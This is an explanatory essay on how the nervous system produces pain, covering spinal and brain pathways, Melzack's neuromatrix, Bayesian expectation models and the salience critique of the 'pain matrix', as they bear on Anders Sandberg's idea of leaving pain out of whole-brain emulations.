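# Distributed Pain Processing and Whether Pain Could Be Switched Off in a Brain Emulation

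## Nociception, pain and brain emulation

Pain is the unpleasant experience that usually comes with injury. Many parts of the nervous system help produce it. A burn or a cut sets off activity in the spinal cord, the brainstem, the thalamus and large areas of the cortex, and researchers have not found one place among them whose loss reliably ends pain. How the brain produces pain matters to a proposal in the ethics of whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical technology that would scan a brain and run a faithful copy of it as software.

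The proposal comes from Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He argues that if it is cruel to pinch a laboratory rat's tail, it may be just as cruel to pinch the simulated tail of an emulated rat. But in a 2015 interview for Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he suggested that emulated animals could have "virtual painkillers which are way better than real painkillers", and explained, "You literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain." In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* he spoke instead of "leaving out pain systems from the simulations".

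Leaving out signals would work only if pain depends on signals that a programmer can distinguish from the rest of the brain's activity. Leaving out a system would work only if the absence of some part of the brain ends pain and leaves the rest of the animal's mind more or less as it was. Sandberg hedged both remarks, and he did not say in either interview which circuit he had in mind.

### Pain and nociception

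Most doctors and researchers use the definition of pain from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP). Since 2020 this has been "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with, or resembling that associated with ...". Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Revised IASP definition of pain* that the 1979 definition ended with "or described in terms of such damage", which seemed to require speech. The task force that revised it wanted a definition that also covered newborn babies, people with severe intellectual disabilities and animals.

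The clause about resemblance also matters for emulations. A simulated hand has no tissue to damage, so an emulated person's pain would most naturally count as pain because it resembled ordinary pain. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner object to the clause in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, arguing that the association prescribes a link between pain and tissue damage and then permits pain without one.

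Nociception is the detection and transmission of signals about actual or threatened tissue damage. It can raise blood pressure or make an arm jerk back, and UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* stresses that either response can occur without pain.

It is easy to find nociception without pain in an operating theatre: *The Consciousness of Pain* points to nociceptive signals in patients under anaesthesia. That case proves less than it might, since an anaesthetised patient is not conscious of anything. The soldiers whom the doctor Henry Beecher described in 1946 were awake. Some men with serious wounds told him that the wounds did not hurt, yet the history *Pain Sensitivity* quotes his observation that such a man would protest as loudly as anybody else when someone bungled putting a needle into his vein. His capacity for pain was intact, and the wound was not producing any. (Nobody recorded from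 the soldiers' nerves, so the nociception is an inference from the state of their bodies.)

Phantom limb pain is the reverse case. People who have lost a hand can feel pain in the missing hand. *Disorders of Consciousness* adds thalamic pain, which follows damage to the thalamus and is not caused by nociception in the body.

### From a burned hand to the cortex

When a hand touches a hot pan, the heat activates nociceptors, sensory neurons with endings in the skin that respond to stimuli strong enough to damage tissue. *The Perception and Endogenous Modulation of Pain* (Ossipov, 2012) describes how the channel protein TRPV1 opens in their membranes above about 43 °C and lets in sodium and calcium ions. The sodium channel Nav1.7 helps turn this influx into electrical impulses that travel up the nerve.

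Two kinds of nerve fibre carry most nociceptive signals. According to *The Role of the Thalamus in Nociception*, Aδ fibres have a thin insulating sheath and conduct at 20 to 30 metres per second, while C fibres have no sheath and conduct at 0.5 to 2 metres per second. Over the roughly one metre from hand to spinal cord, an Aδ signal therefore takes at most a twentieth of a second, and a C signal takes between half a second and two seconds. This fits the common experience of a sharp sting followed by a slower burning.

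Both kinds of fibre end in the dorsal horn, the rear part of the spinal cord's grey matter. They reach its outermost layers, while fibres for ordinary touch end deeper (*Neural Circuitry Polarization in the Spinal Dorsal Horn (SDH)*). Interneurons, which connect only with nearby neurons, can strengthen or weaken the signal before projection neurons send it to the brain. The spinal cord can also pull the hand off the pan by reflex, without a signal from the brain.

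Several bundles of fibres lead upwards from the dorsal horn, the best known of which is the spinothalamic tract. Most of its fibres cross to the other side of the spinal cord and climb to the thalamus, a pair of egg-shaped structures at the centre of the brain through which most sensory information passes on its way to the cortex. On the way they pass through the brainstem, which joins the spinal cord to the rest of the brain and consists, from bottom to top, of the medulla, the pons and the midbrain. *Neuroanatomy of spinal nociception and pain in dogs and cats* describes side branches to the reticular formation, a brainstem network that keeps the brain awake and alert, and to the periaqueductal grey, a column of midbrain neurons that coordinates defensive behaviour.

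The spinoparabrachial tract instead runs to the parabrachial complex in the pons. Some neurons there act as a general alarm for many kinds of threat, including injury (van Strien and Hollmann, 2025, *Pain Perception and Modulation*). These neurons connect directly with the amygdala, a cluster of neurons deep in the temporal lobe that is important for fear, and reach the insula through the thalamus.

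The insula is an area of cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, hidden in the deep groove at the side of each hemisphere. Its rear part, the posterior insula, adjoins the parietal operculum, a flap of cortex that covers it. Both receive nociceptive input from the thalamus. The parietal operculum contains the secondary somatosensory cortex. The primary somatosensory cortex, a strip running down from the top of the head, holds a map of the body's surface. The anterior cingulate cortex lies on the inner front surface of each hemisphere. Researchers link it and the anterior insula to the emotional side of pain. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, takes part in planning and evaluation. Its lower inner part, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, works closely with the nucleus accumbens, a small structure beneath the front of the cortex, to judge rewards.

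An older scheme gave each of these routes a separate function. In it, the lateral thalamus and somatosensory cortices processed where the pain was and what it felt like, the medial thalamus and cingulate cortex processed how unpleasant it was, and a posterior route to the insula processed its intensity. *The Locus Coeruleus in Chronic Pain* still describes a simpler version with two routes. Van Strien and Hollmann consider the scheme too neat because the pathways interconnect far more than it allows and pain often persists after large lesions.

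Signals also travel down from the brain. The periaqueductal grey sends fibres to the rostral ventromedial medulla, a region low in the brainstem that can strengthen or suppress nociceptive signals in the dorsal horn. *Multiple Posterior Insula Projections to the Brainstem Descending Pain Modulatory System* reports that, in mice, the posterior insula sends dense fibres to the parabrachial complex but none to the spinal cord. The brain thus adjusts its own input, and "the signals that would correspond to pain" do not form a single stream that could be blocked at one point.

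### What an emulation is

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic idea as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the work involved. While the animal is alive, researchers record the activity of its neurons and switch some of them on or off to see how the others respond. After its death they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices under a microscope and trace the neurons and their connections. They then write equations for the neurons and synapses and tune them until the model's activity matches the recordings. Researchers have done such work on worms and flies, but nobody has come close to emulating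 a mammal.

An emulation has to do more than a simulation. A simulation need only produce the same outputs as the brain, whereas an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom put this mathematically. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, I its input and O its output. Then

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)),

where f is the rule that carries the brain from one moment to the next and g is the rule that turns its state into behaviour. A model simulates the brain if its outputs stay close enough to O. It emulates the brain if its own rule is the same as f, once one has translated each state of the model into the matching state of the brain.

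This is why an emulator can read and change every part. In a running emulation, x(t) is a long list of numbers in a computer's memory, such as the voltage of a neuron or the strength of a synapse. A program can read or overwrite any of these numbers between steps, and it can save a copy first in case the change goes wrong. Neuroscientists have far less access to living brains. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution.

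However, having access to an emulation does not mean we understand it. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that we might learn everything about the brain's parts and their interactions without gaining any insight into how these produce consciousness. We could still build an emulation, since we can copy what we do not understand. But this lack of insight would be a serious problem for anyone trying to remove pain from one, because they would have to know which numbers to change.

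### Four ways to switch off pain

"Switching off pain" could mean four quite different edits to such a model.

Blocking input changes I, because the programmer stops nociceptive signals before they enter the brain or never generates them. A few people are born with something close to this. Mutations in the gene SCN9A can disable Nav1.7, and Ossipov describes a ten-year-old Pakistani boy with such a mutation who walked on hot coals and stuck knives through his arms as street theatre, apparently without pain. Many people with the condition die in childhood because they feel no pain to warn them of injuries. An emulated body might not need the warning. But blocking input would do nothing for an emulated amputee with phantom pain.

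Deleting a region removes some of the variables in x and the parts of f that govern them. It is the software counterpart of a surgical lesion and, like a lesion, can cause new pain. Damage to the spinothalamic tract, for example, sometimes causes chronic pain.

Silencing chosen neurons in an emulation holds their activity at zero but leaves the cells and their connections in place. The programmer can stop silencing them at any time. The neurons could be a single cell type scattered among cells that do unrelated work, in which case a surgeon could not remove only those neurons from a biological brain.

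The most ambitious edit would correct a brain-wide pattern of activity. A program would repeatedly read activity across many regions, estimate how much pain it reflected, and push the whole pattern towards a painless one as the brain's state changed. Closed-loop stimulation, in which an implanted device adjusts its current in response to what it records, does this crudely through a few electrodes. An emulator could adjust the whole brain at once, but it would need a reliable way to tell painful patterns from painless ones.

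### Necessary, sufficient and merely correlated

All four edits rest on claims about causes. Something is *necessary* for pain if pain cannot occur without it, and *sufficient* if it causes pain by itself when the rest of the nervous system is working normally. Touching a hot pan is usually sufficient for pain, but phantom pain shows that an injury to the hand is not necessary. Removing a brain region tests whether it is necessary, since a patient who loses the region and still feels pain did not need it for pain. Stimulating a region tests whether activity there is sufficient.

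Sandberg's proposal calls for a painkiller that blocks something necessary for pain and dispensable for nearly everything else. The reticular formation is presumably necessary for pain, because a person cannot wake up without it, but blocking it would leave an emulated rat in a permanent coma.

Tests of whether a region is necessary for pain can also mislead. If either of two regions can produce pain without the other, removing only one of them won't stop the pain. Neither region is necessary, so an experimenter who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither produces pain. In an emulation, one could try removing regions in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and twenty regions allow more than a million.

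The fact that a brain region is active during pain does not show that its activity is necessary or sufficient for pain. The muscles that pull a hand away from a hot pan contract almost every time a hand burns, but paralysing them would not relieve the pain. A brain region that is active whenever people are in pain might be producing the pain, reacting to it, or responding separately to the same burn, and brain scans alone cannot settle which. Mano and Seymour (2015), in *Pain*, recall that researchers who saw pain activate the anterior cingulate cortex wrongly concluded that other tasks which activate it must be painful in some way. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore emphasise experiments that silence particular neurons, because these show what the neurons do and not only when they are active.

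Van Strien and Hollmann conclude that no brain region is exclusively dedicated to pain. Mano and Seymour lean the same way but allow that there may be a single region that current imaging cannot detect.

Theories of pain disagree about which brain structures or activity, if any, are necessary for it. Ronald Melzack's neuromatrix theory and later predictive accounts hold that the brain generates pain, using signals from the body as only one source of information. On the salience view, most of the cortex that responds to painful stimuli responds to anything that grabs attention, so its activity is poor evidence of pain. Other researchers make an exception for the posterior insula and parietal operculum, which they think are the only cortical areas that produce pain specifically. Those who use multivariate pain signatures look for pain in a pattern of activity across many regions. Some distinguish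 the intensity of pain from its unpleasantness, and would consider it enough to remove the unpleasantness. Others doubt that pain needs the cortex at all, and look to the thalamus and brainstem. If pain is degenerate, meaning that structurally different parts of the brain can each produce it, then no single part is necessary and there may be no one circuit for Sandberg to leave out.

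## Pain generated by the brain: the neuromatrix and predictive accounts

Until the middle of the twentieth century, most pain research treated pain roughly as a message from the body. Melzack and Katz (2013), in their review *Pain*, call this view specificity theory and trace it to René Descartes. According to the theory, an injury activates special pain fibres, which carry impulses along a spinal pathway to a pain centre in the brain, and the amount of pain matches the amount of damage. If this were right, an emulator could prevent pain by blocking the impulses. Surgeons who accepted the theory treated severe chronic pain by cutting the pathway. Doctors often sent patients with back pain but no sign of disease to psychiatrists.

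Ronald Melzack, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, did as much as anyone to overturn this theory. In 1965 he and the physiologist Patrick Wall proposed that the dorsal horn works like a gate. Activity in thick nerve fibres, which mostly carry touch, tends to close the gate, activity in thin fibres tends to open it, and signals from the brain can do either. This explained how attention or anxiety could change pain, and why rubbing a bumped elbow helps. But because the gate is in the spinal cord, the gate theory did not explain why some people whose brains have lost all contact with the lower part of the cord still feel severe pain below the break.

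### Phantom limbs and phantom bodies

Melzack (1990), in *Phantom limbs and the concept of a neuromatrix*, reports that 95 to 100 per cent of people who lose an arm or a leg go on feeling it. At first the phantom feels normal in size and shape and moves with the rest of the body, so people try to step onto the floor with a leg they no longer have. Some feel a bunion that used to be on the foot, or a tight ring on a missing finger. About 70 per cent have pain in the phantom in the first few weeks, and half still have it seven years later.

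People can feel a phantom limb without having had an amputation. When an anaesthetist numbs the brachial plexus, the bundle of nerves that serves the arm, about 95 per cent of patients report a vivid phantom arm, usually at their side or over the chest, wherever the real arm is. When the patient looks at the real arm, the phantom jumps into it. So people usually still feel an arm after losing almost all signals from it.

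People with spinal cord injuries can feel a phantom of half their body. One man who came off his motorcycle and lost the use of his legs felt for up to fifteen hours as if he were still sitting on it, although he kept trying to get his legs "back down to where they really were". Paraplegics whose spinal cords are completely severed report warmth, itching, fatigue, orgasms and pain in parts of the body from which no spinal signal can reach the brain.

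Melzack relied most heavily on patients who still had severe pain in the phantom body after surgeons had cut completely through their spinal cords. He and the neurosurgeon John Loeser described several of them in 1978. The pain continued even when doctors blocked the sympathetic nerves on both sides. These nerves run in chains alongside the spine and could otherwise have carried signals around the cut.

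If these patients' pain does not begin in the body, it presumably begins above the cut. Melzack rejected the most obvious source, the map of the body's surface in the primary somatosensory cortex, because surgeons had removed that area in amputees and both the phantom and the pain had eventually returned. He also had reports of phantoms in children born without a limb. One had a hand attached directly to the left shoulder but felt a phantom arm half as long as the right arm. A six-year-old born without a leg felt an upper calf and two toes. Melzack thought a child who was only imagining a normal leg would have imagined a whole one.

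From this he concluded that the same brain processes produce the feeling of a phantom and the feeling of an intact body. Signals from the body normally trigger and adjust these processes, but they can run without such signals. He also concluded that genes establish the network responsible and that experience then modifies it.

### The neuromatrix

Melzack called this network the neuromatrix. It consists of loops that connect the thalamus with the cortex, and the cortex with the limbic system, a group of structures important in emotion that includes the amygdala. Signals travel round these loops repeatedly. The loops branch so that different parts of the network can process a signal at the same time, then converge so that the results can interact.

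Every signal that passes through the neuromatrix takes on a pattern that depends on how the network's synapses connect. Melzack called this pattern the neurosignature, and input from the body is "only a 'trigger'" for it. Parts of the network called neuromodules specialise in events such as injury or a change of temperature and add smaller patterns of their own. Melzack and Katz compare the result to a symphony, in which strings and brass contribute differently to one continuous sound. The neurosignature then reaches what Melzack called the sentient neural hub, where it becomes conscious experience, and a similar pattern goes to a second network, the action-neuromatrix, which produces movement.

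Melzack's papers on the neuromatrix do not specify where the sentient neural hub is or how a pattern of impulses becomes a feeling there. This is a large gap in a theory of pain, and it matters even more to anyone hoping to use the theory to remove pain from an emulation, because the hub might be the only place where the pattern becomes pain.

Melzack's neuromatrix is a network for the whole body, and pain is only one of the things it produces. The same loops that make an amputee's phantom hand burn also make her feel that the hand is hers, that it is warm, and that it is resting on her knee. Later researchers borrowed the name for the "pain matrix", the set of regions that respond reliably to painful stimuli, which is much closer to a network for pain. On Melzack's account, deleting the neuromatrix from an emulation would remove the emulated person's sense of having a body. Removing only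 the neuromodule for injury might be more selective, but he did not say where it was, and he did not attribute phantom pain to injury signals.

Melzack proposed different causes for two kinds of phantom limb pain. He thought burning, the most common kind, arises when the neuromatrix loses the input that normally regulates it and its output becomes abnormal. He thought cramping arises because the neuromatrix keeps sending commands to muscles that are no longer there. When no movement follows, the commands become stronger and more frequent, and the person feels them as a clenched, painful hand. These explanations are guesses, but they attribute the two pains to different activity, so an edit that stopped the burning might not stop the cramping.

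One of Melzack's examples fits awkwardly with the idea of a single signature for the whole body. Some people with damage to the right parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the brain, deny that one of their hands belongs to them. They wince or cry out when someone pinches the hand hard, but still deny that it is theirs. Melzack takes this to show that particular brain areas produce the sense of self. It also suggests that the feeling of ownership can fail while the reaction to a pinch remains, which would mean that parts of the neuromatrix can work independently of each other.

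Operations on conscious patients provide better evidence that brain activity can be sufficient for pain. Melzack and Katz describe a surgical team electrically stimulating the thalamus of a woman with angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart. She felt "heart pain like what I took nitroglycerin for", except that it started and stopped suddenly. Her heart tracing, blood pressure and cardiac enzymes did not change, so the pain was not coming from her heart. But such stimulation rarely produces pain in people who do not already have chronic pain, which fits a network shaped by experience and means that the current alone was not enough to cause her pain.

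### Doubts about the neuromatrix

Melzack's claim that the network is innate has the weakest support. He wrote that a *substantial number* of children born without a limb feel a phantom. *Changes in Sensorimotor Cortical Activation in Children Using Prostheses and Prosthetic Simulators* cites postal surveys that put the figure at 8 to 18 per cent, far below the rate among amputees. Phantom pain also seems to be rare in people born without a limb, according to *Body representation in dreams of congenital and early-life amputees*.

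Researchers have tried to evoke a dormant phantom limb by stimulating the brain with magnetic pulses through the skull. *Motor Cortex Representation of the Upper-Limb in Individuals Born without a Hand* reports that the pulses made stump muscles contract in four people who were born without a limb and had never felt a phantom, but did not make any of them feel one. Another group gave the same kind of pulse to a person born without either hand who already had vivid phantoms, and the person felt them move. But the movement often came long after the pulse and lacked the twitch that amputees describe, so it may have had a different source in the brain. Longo, Long and Haggard (2012), in *Mapping the Invisible Hand*, mention another possibility, that people born without a limb build their phantoms from seeing other people's bodies.

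The child with two toes is some evidence against that last idea, and a few clear cases are enough to show that a person can feel a limb without ever having received signals from it. But they do not show that genes build a network that produces *pain* in the limb. Phantom pain is rare in these people, which suggests that a history of input matters a good deal.

Newer evidence from people who once had the limb is more favourable to Melzack. An influential idea was that, after an amputation, neighbouring parts of the somatosensory map take over the missing limb's territory and that this causes the pain. Amplitude's *Does Brain Reorganization Cause Phantom Limb Pain?* describes a study that scanned three people before they lost an arm and repeatedly for several years afterwards, while they moved the real hand and then the phantom one. The researchers found no sign that the map had reorganised.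 The sample is small, but comparing the same person before and after amputation is much more informative than comparing amputees with other people. The brain's map of the arm seems to persist after the arm is gone, as Melzack supposed, although this does not show that the map generates the pain.

Phantom pain may originate below the brain. Scientific American's *Phantom Limbs* describes the oldest explanation, that the cut nerves in the stump grow into nodules called neuromas and keep sending impulses. *Phantom sensation, phantom pain, and stump pain* (1993) attributes phantom pain to neurons in the dorsal horn of the spinal cord that transmit pain signals, and uses Melzack's neuromatrix to explain only the painless sensation that the limb is still there.

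When the spinal cord is severed, cells just above the break lose their input and become overactive. This can explain at least part of the person's pain, which neuromas and the dorsal horn below the injury cannot explain. Melzack and Katz accept this but argue that jumbled, abnormal firing alone could not produce a cramp in a particular muscle, or the feeling of legs pedaling a bicycle until they ache, and that the neuromatrix must give the firing its form. This is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than Melzack's original one. It makes the brain necessary for the character of the pain, which few would dispute, and allows that signals from outside the brain may sustain the pain.

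The neuromatrix theory is also hard to falsify. Melzack wrote that destroying the network is "impossible" because it extends through so much of the brain. If pain returns after an operation, the theory can attribute it to the rest of the network, and if it doesn't, the theory can say that the surgeon disrupted the right loop. Melzack did propose a test, injecting a local anaesthetic into separate parts of the supposed network to see whether the pain stopped. In rats, injections into the lateral hypothalamus (a region at the base of the brain) or the cingulum (a bundle of fibres beneath the cingulate cortex) greatly reduced experimentally induced pain. But the same result would be expected if these regions help to process nociceptive signals. The test could support the neuromatrix only if it worked on pain that has no input. Melzack hoped that it would one day lead to treatments for phantom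 pain.

### Pain as an estimate

Melzack's theory also gives no way to calculate how much pain a person will feel. Predictive accounts do, and they keep his central idea that the brain does not just wait for signals from the body. Büchel, Geuter and colleagues (2014), in *Placebo Analgesia*, argue that the pathways up to the brain and down from it form a loop, through which expectations and incoming signals continually adjust each other. On this view, the pain a person feels is an estimate based partly on signals from nociceptors and partly on expectations from past experience.

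The simplest version uses Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Let E be the pain that someone expects and S the pain that the incoming signals would indicate by themselves. Neither is exact, so one represents each as a bell curve. The narrower the curve, the greater its precision, which is defined as 1 divided by the variance. Call the two precisions πE and πS. The estimate P that best fits both is the one that minimises

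πE(P − E)² + πS(P − S)².

Setting the derivative to zero and solving for P gives

P = (πE × E + πS × S) / (πE + πS),

an average of expectation and input in which each counts in proportion to its precision.

Suppose someone expects a pain of 7 out of 10 and the input from the body indicates 3. If the two are equally precise, the estimate is (7 + 3) / 2 = 5. If the expectation is three times as precise, the estimate is (3 × 7 + 3) / 4 = 6. As the precision of the input falls towards zero, the estimate approaches 7, the value it would have with no input at all.

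One can rearrange the formula to start from the expectation and correct it:

P = E + [πS / (πE + πS)] × (S − E).

The term S − E is the prediction error, here 3 − 7 = −4. When the signal and the expectation are equally precise, half of the error is added to the expectation, which lowers the estimate from 7 to 5. *A Conceptual Framework for Understanding Patient Expectations in Individualised Anaesthesia and Analgesia* notes that attention, emotion and drugs can all change the precision of the error. In principle, then, a drug might leave every nociceptor working and only reduce the weight given to its signals. Such a drug would lessen pain in a patient who expected none but worsen it in one who expected agony.

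### Experiments on expectation

Unlike simpler ideas about placebos, the formula predicts that two people who expect the same amount of relief should get different amounts if one of them has a more precise expectation. *The periaqueductal gray and Bayesian integration in placebo analgesia* (Grahl, Onat and Büchel, 2018) tested this on 62 healthy men. The researchers strapped a heating device to each man's forearm and told him that an electrical treatment would relieve the pain, but the stimulator was off apart from one brief pulse at the start of each run.

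The experimenters first led the men to believe that the sham treatment worked. On trials without it, they applied heat that each man had earlier rated at about 70 on a scale from 0 (no pain) to 100 (unbearable). On trials with it, they secretly lowered the temperature to a level he had rated at about 30. For half of the men this lower temperature was always the same. For the other half it varied from trial to trial around the same average, so the treatment seemed to work well on some trials and badly on others. In the test that followed, all the men received heat at the level they had rated 50, both with and without the sham treatment.

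The men for whom the treatment had been consistent rated the heat 6.95 points lower when they thought the treatment was on. For the others the difference was 1.16 points. If expectation and input were at their intended levels of 30 and 50, a gap of 20 points, the formula implies that expectation had roughly a third of the weight in the first group and roughly 6 per cent in the second. The individual results were scattered, however, with a standard deviation of 25 points in the second group. The comparison also left out 13 men because the variability of their ratings in the training phase did not fit their assigned group.

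Grahl and colleagues then fitted the formula to each of the 62 men separately, using the spread of his ratings as a measure of precision. The predicted size of the placebo effect correlated with the actual size at 0.44, so the model accounted for about a fifth of the differences between the men. The average pain a man had felt during the sham treatment did not predict his placebo effect. The periaqueductal grey was more active in men whose expectations were less precise relative to their sensations. This brain region can turn nociceptive signals in the spinal cord up or down, so its involvement fits the loop that Büchel and colleagues describe.

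However, the researchers compared the Bayesian model with a weak alternative, which assumed that the men had learned nothing from the training and still expected the sham treatment to leave the heat at 70. The Bayesian model fitted clearly better for 31 men, the alternative fitted better for seven, and the data did not favour either for the remaining 24. The experiment therefore shows that experience of a treatment changes later pain, and that consistent experience changes it more. It is much less clear that people combine expectation and input in the exact proportions the formula requires.

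A more direct test is to ask people how confident they are in their expectations. In *The role of pain expectancy and its confidence in placebo hypoalgesia*, Camerone, Tosi and Romano (2025) gave 60 volunteers electric shocks to a finger, always at twice the current each person had first found painful. After a first round of shocks, they connected everyone to an impressive-looking machine that did nothing. They told one group of 20 that it would reduce pain, another that it would increase pain, and a third that it was a sham. Before every shock, the volunteers rated how much pain they expected, from 0 to 10, and how confident they were.

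What the experimenters said affected how much pain people reported. Compared with the control group, pain ratings fell by 0.73 points in the group that expected relief and rose by 0.55 in the group that expected more pain. Both effects lasted through the rest of the session. Skin sweating, which the experimenters recorded as a physical sign of pain, showed no such differences between the groups, but it declined over time in everyone, which may have hidden a small effect.

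Confidence also mattered a little. In the fitted model, each extra point of expected pain went with about 0.23 more points of felt pain in someone with no confidence in the expectation, and about half a point in someone with complete confidence. The formula implies that an expectation with no precision should have no influence. A simpler model, in which confidence did not change the effect of expectation, was 9.39 times better supported by the data.

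Camerone and colleagues put more weight on a second analysis, in which the gap between expected and felt pain was smaller when people were more confident. This is weaker evidence for the Bayesian account than it may seem, because the shocks were always the same. A volunteer who had learned what the shocks felt like would be both confident and accurate, even if confidence had no influence on the pain. The researchers acknowledge that the shocks were highly predictable and that they did not manipulate confidence directly. One earlier study they review found that greater confidence strengthened the effect of expectation, and another found the reverse. In patients with back pain, expectations predicted pain but confidence in those expectations made no difference.

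Brain imaging suggests that the brain's response to sensory input is partly independent of expectation. Geuter, Boll and colleagues gave people heat after cues that signalled how likely it was to hurt. Anterior insula activity, pupil size and sweating followed the pattern that a predictive model implies, while posterior insula activity followed the strength of the heat. Mano and Seymour discuss an experiment in which people deliberately thought about painful heat in ways that made it feel better or worse. This mental effort and the temperature both altered how much the heat hurt, but separate brain activity changed with each.

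These results are compatible with a weighted average, since its two inputs could be represented in different places, but they leave unclear where in the brain, if anywhere, the average itself is represented. Placebos and nocebos also change how the spinal cord responds to painful stimuli. This complicates the formula's separation of E and S, because the person's expectations have already affected S in the spinal cord.

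The case for predictive accounts rests on two very different kinds of evidence. Laboratory experiments show that expectations change pain, usually by a modest amount and in healthy people who are receiving a real painful stimulus. Phantom pain can be excruciating and can last for decades without any stimulus to the missing limb. The experiments don't show that expectation alone can sustain severe pain for years, so they don't establish that phantom pain is an extreme case of the same effect, in which expectation has taken over completely.

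### What blocking the input would do

If a programmer stopped all nociceptive input to an emulated adult in pain, the formula would give one of two results, depending on how the model's circuits process the lack of input.

The emulated brain's circuits might treat the absence of pain signals as reliable evidence that nothing is wrong. The input is then 0 with a high precision. If the emulated person expects a pain of 7, and the input is nine times as precise as the expectation, the estimate falls to 0.7. That becomes the new expectation, and the pain soon vanishes. But the circuits might instead treat the absence of signals as missing information. The input then has a precision of zero, so the estimate and the next expectation both stay at 7, and the pain continues because no input lowers it.

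Other predictive models imply something in between. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* describes one in which the pain at each moment is a weighted sum of the present sensation and the pain a moment earlier. If the sensation is zero and the weight on past pain is one half, a pain of 7 fades to 3.5, then 1.75, and so on. The pain lasts only if that weight is close to 1.

Grahl's and Camerone's experiments cannot tell us which of these is right, because the painful stimulus always came. The amputees are more informative. Half of them still have phantom pain after seven years, so the loss of a limb's normal signals clearly does not work as a reliable all-clear in everyone. (If the dorsal horn is producing the pain, these figures tell us less about the brain, and a programmer could help by blocking the signals higher up.)

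People born with a disabled Nav1.7 channel apparently feel no pain, but this may not contradict the view that the brain can generate pain without input from the body. They have never learned to expect pain from a burn, just as people born without a limb, who seldom have phantom pain, have never learned to expect pain from that limb. Unless the scan came from an animal or person with such a condition, an emulation would start with synapses shaped by a lifetime of painful experience. Blocking its input would be more like an amputation or a spinal injury than like being born without the channel.

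Blocking an emulation's sensory input might even cause pain. Melzack and Katz report that in patients with severed spinal cords and unpleasant sensations below the injury, neurons in the thalamus became overactive in just those regions that had lost their normal input. An accurate emulation of a human brain would reproduce this tendency, so leaving out the signals from an emulated leg might eventually cause burning pain that seems to come from that leg.

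## The salience view: most responses to painful stimuli are not specific to pain

If pain can continue after signals from the body stop, an emulator might switch off activity in the brain instead of blocking the input. The obvious targets are the regions that brain scans consistently show responding to painful stimuli, namely the primary and secondary somatosensory cortices, the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the thalamus. Many researchers call these regions the pain matrix, a name that suggests silencing them would end pain. The neuroscientists André Mouraux, Giandomenico Iannetti and Valéry Legrain argue instead that most of this activity is a response to salience, a stimulus's power to capture attention, and that a loud noise or a flash of light can produce much the same activity.

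### How the neuromatrix became the pain matrix

Melzack's neuromatrix generated the whole experience of having a body, and pain was one of its many products. *A multisensory investigation of the functional significance of the "pain matrix"* (Mouraux, Diukova and colleagues, 2011) points out that later researchers changed the idea when they added the word "pain" to the name. Some thought pain emerges from the flow of information among all the regions, which is close to Melzack's view except that they were interested only in pain. Others treated the matrix as a set of pain regions with separate functions, such as locating a pain or making it unpleasant.

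Researchers chose the regions of the "pain matrix" partly on the basis of assumptions. The amygdala and prefrontal cortex can also respond to painful stimuli, but according to *The Pain Matrix Reloaded* (Legrain, Iannetti and colleagues, 2011), researchers often left them out because their responses were inconsistent or because they were thought to deal with emotion or attention in general. Researchers kept the insula and anterior cingulate cortex, although these also respond to many things besides pain.

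Researchers then began to infer that any stimulus or experience that activated the matrix was painful. Some concluded that social rejection shares brain mechanisms with physical pain. Others took activity in the matrix as evidence that patients in a minimally conscious state, who show only slight and inconsistent signs of awareness, can feel pain. Brain responses to painful stimuli have also appeared as evidence in legal cases.

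*Disorders of Consciousness* describes an experiment on 15 patients who were awake but showed no sign of awareness. Strong electric shocks to a nerve in the arm activated the midbrain, thalamus and primary somatosensory cortex, but not the secondary somatosensory cortex, which did respond in healthy volunteers. Concluding from this that the patients felt no pain requires assuming that pain depends on the missing activity.

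### Reverse inference

Reasoning from brain activity back to an experience is called reverse inference. Most pain experiments go in the other direction. Researchers hurt volunteers and record which regions respond, which tells them how likely a response is when there is pain. A test for pain needs the probability of pain when there is a response, and Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(pain | response) = P(response | pain) × P(pain) / P(response),

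where the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose someone in a scanner experiences 100 striking events, 10 of them painful, and a brain region responds to 9 of the painful ones. If the region also responds to 45 of the 90 painless events, only 9 of its 54 responses, or one in six, occur during pain. If it responds to just one painless event, 9 of its 10 responses occur during pain. The region responds to pain equally often in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often it responds to painless events.

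Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain* gives the example of the upper part of the anterior cingulate cortex, which neuroscientists have linked with attention, working memory and the monitoring of conflicts as well as pain. Activity there could therefore reflect any of these.

Stronger responses to more intense pain are only weak evidence that these regions are specific to pain. A stronger stimulus usually stands out more, so a region that tracked only salience would show the same relationship. To separate the two explanations, researchers must change how much a stimulus captures attention without changing how much it hurts, or use stimuli that capture attention without hurting.

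### Responses that part company with pain

Much of this work uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. A laser pulse that briefly heats the skin produces a wave of activity, much of it from the parietal operculum, insula and cingulate cortex. Iannetti and his colleagues gave people three identical painful pulses, one second apart, at each of four strengths. The wave after the first pulse was larger when the pulse hurt more. The second and third pulses hurt as much as the first, but their waves were smaller.

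The wave seems to shrink because the person's brain can predict the pulse. Legrain and colleagues reject the explanation that the neurons needed longer than a second to recover, because the wave does not shrink when the interval between pulses varies unpredictably, even if it is sometimes as short as a quarter of a second.

Changing the stimulus has the opposite effect. In one of Legrain's experiments, people responded to visual stimuli while a laser repeatedly heated one part of the back of the left hand. On 17 per cent of trials, it heated another part of the hand at the same intensity. The pulses in the new place produced larger waves and slowed responses to the next visual stimulus, which suggests that the change drew people's attention away from the task.

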